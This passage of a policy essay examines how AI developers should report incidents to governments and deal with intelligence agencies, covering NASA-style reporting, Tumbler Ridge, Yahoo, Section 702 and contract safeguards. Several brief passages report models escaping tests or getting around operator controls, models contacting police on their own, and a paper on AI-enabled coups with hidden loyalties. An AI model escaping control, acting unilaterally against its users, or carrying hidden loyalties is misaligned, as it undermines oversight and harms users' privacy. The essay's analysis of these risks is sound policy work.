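Developers already have other places to send reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. This narrow category covers deaths and injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The visa applications and the murder tip probably fall outside it.

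The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act sets no specific deadlines, but a voluntary code of practice does, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

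The best-known system for reporting near misses is in aviation, and it began after a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

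The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics write to NASA, whose analysts may phone them to clarify details. The analysts then remove names and anything else that would identify the people involved before passing the lessons to the FAA.

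| Channel | Recipient | Deadline | Limits on use | Protection for the reporter | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | A task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence | "Immediately", with no fixed number of hours | None announced | None confirmed | No system announced |
| California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury | The office may pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government | Exempt from public records requests, but no immunity | Annual summary without names, from 2027 |
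| EU rules for general-purpose models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Confidentiality rules, with use for enforcement allowed | Trade secrets protected, but no immunity | No general duty to publish reports |
| NASA's aviation system | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | None, but 10 days to qualify for a waiver of penalties | The FAA may not use reports for enforcement, except for accidents and crimes | Names removed, and penalties waived for many unintentional violations | Public database without names |

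NASA's aviation safety reporting system has received more than two million reports. It works largely because the people who collect the reports can't punish anybody. In the American arrangements for AI, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can punish companies, helps to lead the body asking for reports. The government's civilian testing body would be a more natural recipient, but the informal reporting line to the White House that the Associated Press described would leave developers unsure who else would read their reports.

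The problem is serious because a good report contains the evidence an opponent in court would want. Hoefer points out that it may include what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. The simplest remedy is to promise not to use reports against the companies that file them, but critics of the industry dislike this kind of promise. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* objects to a Senate proposal that would shield major technology firms just as AI is making data less secure. EPIC's concern is reasonable, because a person whose medical records leaked should be able to sue. A narrower rule could keep the report itself out of court while letting victims and regulators prove the same facts with other evidence.

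NASA's reporting system also has limits as a model for AI. Hundreds of thousands of people fly, direct or repair aircraft in the United States, so a report without a name is anonymous. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an account of a model escaping from a particular kind of test would often identify the company. NASA's system also excludes accidents, for good reason. If a developer's model damages an organisation's computers, the organisation has to know which developer to call.

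However, NASA's approach fits near misses well. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA invite developers to share both incidents and near misses with all three agencies. Near misses are events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an agent getting around its operator's controls without instructions to do so, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An agent that follows hidden instructions from an attacker doesn't count, because somebody instructed it. An AI version of NASA's system could instead take reports from individual engineers, who often know about a near miss before their managers do, and give the agencies only the lessons.

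### When a safety report helps an attacker

A thorough incident report can also show people how to repeat the incident. An engineer who wants to stop a model from escaping again needs to know which software flaw it used and how, and anyone who wants to exploit that flaw needs the same information.

Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required the makers of software and network equipment to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. Repairs often take weeks, so the government has a list of unfixed flaws in the meantime. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months after Alibaba did not promptly report a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. An engineer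 at the cloud business had found the flaw and told Log4j's makers.

In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the industry ministry's system passed reports of software flaws to other bodies, including parts of the Ministry of State Security, which hacks foreign governments and companies. Microsoft had already seen Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws in the rule's first year and thought the rule was a likely reason. In 2025, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to security companies in countries that require such reports, including China.

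This evidence is circumstantial. Better researchers or more money could also explain the increase, and outsiders can't easily tell whether hackers learned of a flaw from a report or found it themselves. But Cary and Del Rosso established that the reports reach an agency with strong reasons to use them, and a company that complies with the rule can't prevent that.

The American system is much less coercive. GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, is voluntary, although the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, helps run it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours the scheme, worries mainly that companies will hold back because sharing flaws could expose them to lawsuits (FDD, 2026). Companies might also hold back because they don't know whether the government will repair a flaw or keep it for its own use.

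American agencies have kept software flaws secret. The NSA used a weakness in Microsoft Windows for about five years and warned the company only in 2017, after someone stole the NSA's attack tool. Hackers then used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted dozens of hospital trusts in England. The NSA found that weakness without a company's report, but such a report could reveal another one to the agency.

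A developer can reduce this risk by reporting the facts of the incident separately from the method of entry. The victim and the authorities need to know quickly which system the model entered, when, and what it touched. That information has little offensive use once the victim has closed the gap. The developer can send the method of entry first to whoever has to repair the software, and to security agencies only after the repair, unless an attack is under way and an agency can help stop it. A developer in China does not have this choice, because its 48-hour reporting deadline passes before the repair is finished.

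### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A developer that reports its own model mostly exposes its own conduct, but one that reports a user exposes what may be a private conversation. The user normally has no chance to explain before the police read it.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account over descriptions of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed what to do and that some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but told nobody outside the company, because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. It contacted the police after the shooting.

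Nobody can know whether an earlier report to police would have saved the victims. Police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. A report eight months before the attack might have led to another visit with no result, or it might have persuaded an officer to take the guns again. Closing the account achieved little by itself, since the killer opened a second one that OpenAI noticed only after the shooting.

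Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. The company then said it had loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before staff would consider a referral. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules, and it set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

The new threshold is easy to defend after eight deaths, since a person planning a murder has no reason to tell a chatbot the date. But the blame OpenAI faced gives every developer a reason to report too much, because missing a killer leads to lawsuits and questions from ministers, while a police visit to an innocent person will rarely make the news.

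### Most alarms will be false

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and in a given year 100 of them plan a serious attack and give some sign of it in their messages. An automated filter detects 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand. Even a filter this good would flag about 100,000 innocent people along with the 95 dangerous ones, so only about one flagged user in a thousand would be planning an attack.

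Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they dismiss 99 per cent of the innocent users and keep 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, the company reports to the police 76 people who are planning an attack and 1,000 who are not, or about 13 innocent people for each dangerous one.

If the company then loosens its criteria after a shooting, its reviewers might report 90 of the 95 dangerous users but dismiss only 95 per cent of the innocent ones. The police would receive 14 more useful reports and 4,000 more false ones, or about 286 extra false reports for each extra useful one. All these figures are invented, but when threats are this rare, false reports will outnumber useful ones unless the filter and the reviewers are almost perfect.

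Whether the looser criteria are worth it depends on what the police do with a report. If an officer rings the doorbell, talks to the user for ten minutes and keeps no record, many people would accept 286 such visits for a real chance of preventing a school shooting. If armed police break down the door, some false alarms may end in a death. The 4,000 extra reports would also take officers away from other work, including, perhaps, properly investigating the 14 useful reports.

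Even a mistake that the police quickly correct can do lasting harm. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures for the doctor. Google's filters flagged the images as child abuse, and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, so he lost years of emails and photographs.

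Text is often harder to judge than a photograph. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* notes that neither a model nor a person can reliably tell whether a user is planning a murder or writing a murder mystery. People also tell chatbots about violent thoughts because they want the thoughts to stop. If they expect to be reported to the police, some will stop asking for help, and nobody will be able to count how many.

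The article is about models that contact the police themselves, as Claude did in some of Anthropic's experiments. It predicts that once officials know a model can inform on users, they will insist that it does. Direct reporting would remove the human reviewers, who in the example above dismiss 99,000 false alarms. The Philadelphia tip was an unreviewed message to the police from a model that had witnessed nothing, and it did no harm only because a spam filter caught it.

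This problem is smaller for reports about hackers. In 2025 Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. It had records of actual break-in attempts, so it didn't have to guess what a person might do later. A security agency was also a more sensible recipient than a town's police force, because security agencies track foreign hackers.

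The local police are usually a better choice than an intelligence agency for reporting a threat of violence, because they can visit the person, speak to the family and find out whether there are guns in the house. An intelligence agency can add little unless the threat involves terrorism or a foreign state, and it is more likely to keep the conversation and combine it with other records about the user. American law allows a company to give the authorities a user's messages without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A developer that reports voluntarily can choose who receives the report, send only the relevant messages and publish how many people it reports each year. It could also ask the police how many of those reports turned out to be justified, because it cannot otherwise tell whether its threshold for reporting is too low.

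## Does it matter which state the agency serves?

Anthropic supplies the NSA but will not sell to companies under Chinese control. In September 2025 it extended that ban to any company whose majority owners are in China or another country it does not serve. It argued that the governments of those countries can force companies to share data and help intelligence services. The policy fits a view many people find obvious, that a developer may work with the security agencies of democracies but should refuse those of repressive states.

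Elections alone can't justify treating one state's security agencies differently from another's. In the 1960s the FBI answered to elected presidents, yet it tapped Martin Luther King's telephones, bugged his hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

A better justification is that the agency faces outside checks. Public laws can limit what it may do, independent judges can refuse its requests, and legislators can question its officials or let its powers expire. People it has wronged may be able to sue. The agency's treatment of dissidents gives some idea of whether these safeguards work. They failed King, who was dead by the time a Senate committee exposed the FBI's campaign against him in the mid-1970s. But the committee's findings led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, which required a court's approval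 for much of this spying. Nobody in East Germany could investigate the Stasi until the government fell.

### Yahoo and Shi Tao

In April 2004 Shi Tao, a newspaper editor in Changsha, China, used his Yahoo account to email a pro-democracy website in the United States. The email summarised a government order telling the media to play down the 15th anniversary of the 1989 crackdown on protesters, according to Amnesty International USA's *Imprisoned for Peaceful Expression*. Yahoo's Hong Kong company gave the Chinese authorities information that linked the sender's internet address to the newspaper's telephone number and office. According to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence* (2005), a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for disclosing state secrets and cited Yahoo's information in its decision.

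Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang answered that "we have to comply with local law" and that the authorities do not tell the company why they want information. His first point applies only if the law required Yahoo to help. But the Hong Kong company came under Hong Kong's own laws, according to The Independent's *Yahoo! 'gave e-mail details that helped jail Chinese writer'*. Journalists' groups could not find out what the "legal order" was or how Yahoo had checked it.

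His second point looked weaker in 2007, when the Dui Hua Foundation, a human rights group, published what appeared to be the original request. It came from the Beijing State Security Bureau and gave the suspected offence as illegally providing state secrets to foreign bodies. Chinese authorities had often used that charge against journalists, so Yahoo's staff had good reason to ask questions. Yahoo later apologised, and in 2007 settled a lawsuit on behalf of Shi and another journalist, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese man convicted via Yahoo email free*. Shi spent more than eight years in prison.

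The request may have been lawful in China, so legality is an unreliable safeguard. Yahoo could cite Chinese law in its defence, but that law also made Shi's email a crime. A developer that allows an agency "all lawful uses" of its model likewise relies on the law to limit those uses.

### Yahoo against the US government

Yahoo resisted much more at home. The Protect America Act of 2007 let the government direct communications companies, without a warrant for each target, to help it watch people it reasonably believed were outside the United States. Yahoo refused, arguing that the directives violated its customers' rights under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

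The government took Yahoo to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret. Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, told the judges that terrorists were using Yahoo and that further delay could do the country great harm. After a court unsealed the documents, Yost (2014) reported in *U.S. threatened Yahoo with daily fine if it did not comply* that government lawyers had also complained that the court should never have let Yahoo challenge the directives.

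In April 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to comply and refused to suspend the order during an appeal. The government asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week (ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*). Its own lawyers called the fine "coercive", according to Techdirt's *Yahoo Threatened With A Secret $250,000 Per Day Fine*. After 12 weeks Yahoo would have owed more than $7 billion, about as much as its 2008 revenue. The appeal took almost 17 weeks, longer than Yahoo could afford to wait, so it began to comply.

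The appeals court upheld the order in August. According to a later U.S. Department of Justice statement, the judges let Yahoo argue on its customers' behalf but found the surveillance reasonable because of a "matrix of safeguards". Officials then showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Yahoo became part of PRISM, a programme that gave the NSA access to communications held by American internet companies. The public learned of PRISM in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

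Yahoo got two hearings in the United States and, as far as anyone knows, none in China. That is a real difference, even though Yahoo lost both times. The case also had some effect later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*, Yahoo won the release of most of the records between 2013 and 2016. Yahoo said they showed the value of a reform that lets an outside advocate argue before the surveillance court.

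But the American system was more secretive than the Chinese one about Yahoo's part. The Chinese court named Yahoo in its verdict within a year of the company's help, while the American courts kept its name sealed for about five years. Shi could find out who had identified him, whereas most PRISM targets never learned they were targets.

### What Chinese developers can refuse

A Chinese developer may have hardly any choice about whether to engage. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help, and Articles 16 and 17 let officials question people, read their files and commandeer their equipment and buildings. Tanner (2017) points out in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that the law does not define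 intelligence work. It also provides no stated right to refuse and no procedure for suing over an improper demand. It punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work but does not specify whether a mere refusal counts as obstruction.

When Western governments cited Article 7 as a reason to exclude equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, Huawei's lawyers argued that the law does not oblige companies to spy for China abroad or build secret access into their products. They could rely on the words "according to law" and on Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and people's lawful interests. Legislators may also have added limits. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* suggested that the draft's "strict approval procedures" for official data requests might narrow Article 14, and the final law of 2021 kept that phrase.

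Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied to Huawei in 2019 that the law's wording matters little if no company could hold the government to it. His argument seems stronger. American law also compels companies, as it did Yahoo, but judges independent of the NSA decide whether a demand is lawful. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, whose interests the intelligence agencies serve. A narrower Article 7 would therefore not help a developer much unless someone independent could enforce it.

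The agencies' purpose also matters. Under Article 11, they help identify and punish people who harm the state's interests. An essay published by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, notes that related regulations extend to "fabricating or distorting facts", which could easily cover a critical journalist.

Most public evidence of what Chinese AI companies do for these agencies comes from American officials, who are not neutral. In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence operations and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records connected with the army. In November the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving the authorities customer data and AI services. Alibaba denied it, and neither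 news organisation could verify the claims. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a list that named Alibaba among companies it considers linked to China's military, then withdrew the list the same day.

The procurement records don't by themselves show that DeepSeek helped the military. The company publishes its models for anyone to download, so an army unit can use one without its help or knowledge. The charge about customer data is more serious, because only the company could hand over that data.

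A Chinese developer would bear less blame for work it was compelled to do, but no one has shown that Article 7 compels companies to bid for military contracts. Chinese law may also compel foreign companies' local Chinese employees to help the intelligence agencies, according to the US government's National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023). A developer with an office in Shanghai might therefore assist an agency without its board deciding to.

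Even so, a rule against ever dealing with a repressive state is too broad. If an American developer's model breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai, the developer should warn the hospital even if the police will read the warning. Such a warning gives the police little they could use against dissidents, far less than the records of Chinese users would.

### Taking money from the Gulf

Anthropic has also had to decide whether to let repressive states own part of it. In July 2025 WIRED reported on a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that the money would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, that rivals were taking it, and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that it would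 be hard to run a business on the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success.

Amodei was willing to accept money from investors who got no say in the company, but he opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because whoever controls the computers could seize or use what runs on them. This distinction between funding and control is sensible, since a government with the computers on its territory might be able to make Claude read a dissident's messages, which a shareholder without votes could not do.

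He also saw a weakness in his plan: investors who might put in more money later would have some soft power over the company. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could get without further concessions and then holding firm. Critics called the plan hypocritical, since Amodei had long argued that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI. They could also point out that "our rivals are taking it" repeats the replacement argument and would excuse taking money from almost any investor.

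Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and in February 2026 the Emirati fund MGX helped lead another, worth $30 billion. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. Reuters reported in 2019 that former NSA staff had helped the Emirates spy on activists, including Ahmed Mansoor, who was by then serving a ten-year sentence for his posts online. MGX's investment makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that it keeps its distance from repressive states, though it doesn't make the company complicit in what happened to Mansoor years earlier. The investment also gives the head of a security apparatus a financial relationship with a company that supplies the NSA.

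### Section 702 and foreigners

The distinction between democratic and repressive states works best for people who live in the democracy. Section 702 of FISA, which replaced the law Yahoo had fought, let American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains the procedure:

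1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote rules for choosing targets, limiting what the agencies kept about Americans, and searching the results.
2. The surveillance court reviewed the rules and could approve them for up to a year.
3. The agencies chose the targets themselves and directed companies to help.

The targets only had to be non-Americans whom the agencies reasonably believed to be abroad and expected to provide foreign intelligence. They did not have to be spies or criminals. The Director's office estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). To target a person in the United States in this way, the NSA would normally need a judge to find probable cause that the person was working for a foreign power.

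Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a week after the Senate refused to take up a renewal that the House had passed. Collection continued because existing authorisations stay in force until 17 March 2027. Companies must still obey directives issued under these authorisations, and the surveillance court can punish any that don't. Jay Clayton told a hearing in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to comply (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). By mid-November, legislators had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

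The main dispute in Congress is over how the agencies handle Americans' messages. When an American emails a target, the agencies collect the message too, and the FBI can search for it later without a warrant. Recorded FBI searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, claims that over 99 per cent now follow the rules. But a compliance rate based on recorded searches leaves out any that went unrecorded. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of an unpublished ruling in which the surveillance court criticised agencies for using filters to pick out Americans' messages without recording this as a search.

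Defenders of Section 702 can point to considerable evidence. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The surveillance court can also refuse government requests. In January 2025 it refused a surveillance technique under another part of FISA, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025). Congress let a major spying power lapse despite objections from the people who use it, which China's legislature would not do.

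None of this does much to protect a teacher in Nairobi. Reformers want the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, but the agencies could still search for hers without one. A 2022 executive order restricts surveillance of foreigners and gives people from the European Union and a few other places a way to complain. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes these restrictions as self-imposed by the president, so a president could also remove them.

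A serious argument for treating foreigners differently is that surveillance is most dangerous when the agency can arrest the person it watches, and the NSA can't arrest a teacher in Kenya. But it can share what it learns with a government that can, or with armed forces that can kill her. An AI developer also can't simply adopt the American government's priorities, because it has no citizens. The teacher may be its customer on the same terms as somebody in Ohio, and her nationality doesn't make her conversations with a chatbot less private.

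Those conversations could also become targets. In 2024 Congress let the government compel more kinds of companies to help. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the law now covers a "dizzying range" of organisations. It probably covers a developer that stores users' chats, though no public record shows the government applying it to one. A developer could therefore have to hand over a foreign user's data even if it refused every contract with the NSA.

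### When the agency changes hands

A developer that trusts a democratic agency also has to trust whoever will run it later. In 2026 Trump briefly put Bill Pulte, a political loyalist who had been regulating mortgages, in charge of the office that coordinates American intelligence. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewing Section 702 collapsed, although leading Democrats on the intelligence committees later returned to supporting it. Many legislators trusted the same surveillance power less under Pulte.

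Oversight can weaken in the same way. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports Section 702, said there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since Congress tightened the rules in 2024. But Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026) says it isn't clear how the public would learn of any abuse, because Trump effectively gutted the independent privacy board in January 2025.

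*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines an extreme case. People planning a coup have always needed the obedience of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might seize power without them. Davidson and his colleagues worry about systems built to obey one leader, systems with deliberately hidden loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful models.

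This risk lasts as long as the agency keeps the model. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that people willing to abuse an agency take control of it. Over ten years, the chance that they take control of an agency holding a model is about 18 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is a guess, and a coup is much less likely than ordinary abuse, such as using an agency against political opponents. But the agency may well still have the model after the officials who promised to use it properly have left, and under Trump's memorandum of June 2026 the developer could not switch it off.

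The coup argument doesn't support refusing every democratic agency, though. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include the heads of AI companies among the people who might seize power, and a government that can inspect those companies makes such a seizure harder. They recommend that AI systems obey the law rather than any one leader, that independent testers look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems. A developer worried about coups would therefore have reason to give courts and legislators good models too, so that the people supervising the NSA are at least as well equipped as the agency.

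### Rivals who never ask

The usual reply to all these doubts is that refusing democracies helps states that don't need a developer's consent. China's government can demand help from a Chinese developer, while the American government mostly has to negotiate. If American developers refuse their own agencies, Chinese agencies may end up with better tools for spying and war, and people in democracies would lose more freedom to a hostile power than their own agencies would have taken. Amodei made a version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, where he argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents.

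The argument is persuasive where the two sides compete. If Chinese state hackers are using AI to find flaws in American power stations, the people who depend on those stations are safer when American defenders have models at least as good. The argument doesn't justify helping the FBI search Americans' messages, since that takes no capability away from China.

It also assumes that a refusal would leave the agencies without good models. One developer's refusal would not, because the Pentagon has other suppliers. If every leading developer refused, the loss could be serious until Congress passed a law compelling their help, which might take too long in a crisis.

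A Chinese engineer could make the same argument, citing PRISM and the NSA's experiments with Mythos on Chinese networks to conclude that her country's agencies need the best models for protection. If both sides reason this way, each gives its agencies more and treats the other's response as proof that it was right. An American developer can answer that its government has courts, a free press and elections, and that hers does not. That answer is good only while those institutions can restrain the agency the developer is supplying, so a developer that relies on it has a reason to resist demands that would weaken them.

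## Which terms make engagement more defensible?

Courts and legislators may take years to discover that an agency is misusing a model. A developer can try to protect people sooner by writing conditions into its agreement with the agency. Most conditions proposed by critics and developers address a real objection to engagement, but several are hard to enforce because the developer can't see what the agency is doing.

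### One agreement for testing, another for use

The NSA's experiment with Mythos covered both American defences and weaknesses in foreign networks. To prevent a test from becoming an operation, a developer could sign an agreement that covers only tests, and require its board to approve a second agreement before any operational use. The testing agreement would name the model, the staff who may run it and the date by which they must delete it. It would also set rules for handling the findings, which might, for example, require the agency to tell a router's manufacturer within 90 days about a flaw exposed by a test.

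Developers already have testing agreements with civilian bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary work with the American and British bodies. Those bodies don't run missions, so they have little reason to keep a model after testing it.

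No developer has published a similar agreement with the NSA. Such an agreement would be harder to keep, because an analyst who also works on intelligence can't forget what she learned in a test. The agency would also resist promising to reveal every flaw it finds. If the tests ran on the developer's computers, the agency would at least have no copy of the model to delete.

### Restrictions in writing

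Use restrictions answer part of the complicity objection, because a developer that forbids a use makes clear that it doesn't intend to take part in it. Each restriction should describe the forbidden act, such as compiling profiles of people from bulk phone-location records, so that an engineer or a judge could tell whether someone had broken it. A ban on "unlawful surveillance" leaves the agency's lawyers to decide what it covers, and it shrinks whenever the law is changed to allow more surveillance. The contract should also specify who settles disputes and what the developer may do about a breach.

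Anthropic's restrictions named the forbidden acts, but the Pentagon would not accept them in a new contract. Microsoft had a restriction in force but did not notice an apparent breach for about three years.

### How Microsoft found out

Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, reportedly began storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in 2022. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the Guardian, reports that the unit's commander approached Microsoft because military servers could not hold so much material. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in the unit, helped it use the cloud from its own bases. Intelligence sources said officers used the calls to prepare airstrikes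 in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms. The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August. Microsoft told the newspaper that it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. It then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and 50 days after the article appeared it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

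The lawyers searched Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and emails without opening the stored files. They found evidence of storage in the Netherlands and use of AI services that supported parts of the Guardian's report. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy promises to customers. Those promises also protect people. A hospital, for example, would not want its cloud supplier to read patients' records whenever the supplier suspected a breach of contract.

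Once Microsoft had the evidence, it could act within weeks, because the services ran on its own computers and its terms gave it grounds to end them. But ending the services did not destroy the recordings, which the unit planned to move to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian's sources. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reports that by May 2026 Israel had moved some of its defence systems to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry expected to renew its Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale. Microsoft probably ended its own contribution to the surveillance without stopping it.

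In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft promises closer checks before it signs national security contracts, and regular reviews when circumstances change. Such checks might have caught the project before it began, if the company's Israeli office had been open about it. Globes, an Israeli newspaper, reported that headquarters had investigated whether the office had been open. The head of that office left in May, but the summary doesn't mention him. EFF, a digital rights group, complains that Microsoft has not fully disclosed its findings or which services it suspended.

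### Checking a network the developer can't see

Microsoft at least had its own records of how much storage the unit used. It has no such records when a customer runs its software on private servers or on a government cloud that another company supports, so it excluded both from its first review. A developer whose model runs on a classified network also lacks such records.

Tamper-evident records could help. The model would log every request, along with a digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Each day the agency would send the developer the latest fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the requests. If someone later deleted an entry, an inspector with a security clearance could recalculate the fingerprints and find that they no longer matched the developer's copies.

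The inspector would then read a random sample of the requests. If a fraction *p* of them break the rules and the inspector reads *n*, the chance of finding at least one breach is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If one request in 1,000 breaks the rules, an inspector who reads 3,000 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a breach. If only one in 100,000 does, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. The inspector would do better to start with the requests that look most dangerous. A contract could let the inspector read risk scores like those Claude Gov gave each request.

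An agency could still defeat this system by running a second copy with the log switched off. The inspector might also miss a breach that looks like ordinary work, since a request to translate a phone call is the same whether the caller is a terrorist or a journalist. Someone also has to employ the inspector. The Defense Department inspector general's office could do this, but Trump dismissed the last holder of the post in January 2025. OpenAI relies partly on its own engineers with clearances, who may notice a breach but be unable to tell their managers, who lack clearances. No agency is publicly known to have accepted a record system like this one.

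### Publishing a summary

A published summary would help people outside the agreement judge it. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) objects that the order doesn't require officials to give Congress even an unclassified summary, and that developers without security clearances may not learn how their own models scored. A useful summary would give details that wouldn't help a hacker: the number of models tested, how long the government kept each one, and whether any test led a developer to change a model before release.

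For software flaws, the summary should include how many the agency found, how many it reported for repair, and how long it waited before reporting them. Past figures have left out the most important parts. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say whether it had used them first. The US government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, without saying how many it had kept. Even a complete count could mislead, because it would give the Windows flaw behind WannaCry the same weight as any other flaw.

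Developers also limit what outside testers publish about them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed the text and possibly removed parts of it. A better rule would require the company to give a reason for each removal and let the evaluator tell readers when a removal affects the conclusion.

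### Who assesses the assessors?

An assessor independent of both developers and agencies can answer the complaint that they judge their own work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a "covered" model and then decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch a mistake.

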